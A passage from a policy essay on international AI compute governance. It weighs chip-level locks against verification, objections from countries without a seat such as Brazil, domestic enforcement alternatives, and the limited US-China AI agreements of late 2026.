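A lock inside the chip would work without a government's cooperation, so a nuclear power is unlikely to let a rival help control it. For the United States and China, verification with responses agreed in advance seems more realistic. Automatic blocking is better suited to domestic law, because a court can order a mistaken block lifted.

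### Countries without a seat

Most countries make no advanced AI chips, host no large provider and would have no vote on the Executive Council, though it could invite them to its debates. Brazil, for example, already depends on US licences for advanced chips. Under the draft treaty, a country that refused to join could not buy AI chips from any member, so joining would hardly be voluntary.

These countries have good grounds for objecting. They would have to obey rules written by the two governments with the most to gain from keeping others behind, and their own courts could not restore a service that a foreign authority had cut off. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty caused similar resentment because it lets five countries keep weapons that the rest are forbidden to have. Supporters of a compute treaty can reply that an AI disaster would cross borders, and that Brazil has no say today over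 what American and Chinese companies train. Those are reasons to have some international rule, but they don't justify denying Brazil a vote.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver of new rules. If every approver had to consent, the group could veto a restriction aimed at its members, though the members would first have to agree with each other. They also describe licences issued by the government of the country where the chip is. If a chip were in Brazil, for example, Brazilian courts could hear appeals, but a government that wanted a forbidden model could license its own run.

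Countries could also accept duties without giving any foreign body the power to shut off compute. Under international law, states have a duty to take reasonable care that nobody uses their territory to cause serious harm to others. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states meet this duty, where it applies, by regulating their own providers through measures such as identity checks and targeted suspensions. The enforcer would then be a domestic agency that local voters and courts could control. A country with few inspectors might struggle to regulate its providers, and the duty would be hard to enforce against a country that did not try.

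### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on much less than any of these designs assume. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to exchanging views but not to inspections or limits. The next exchange was due by November. Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

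Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This understanding does not appear in any of the written statements from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). It concerns the use of weapons, not the training of models.

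Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out an international body with power over American chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip controls. The incident channel is the most practical result so far, because a government that detected a dangerous training run would at least have an agreed way to ask the other about it.
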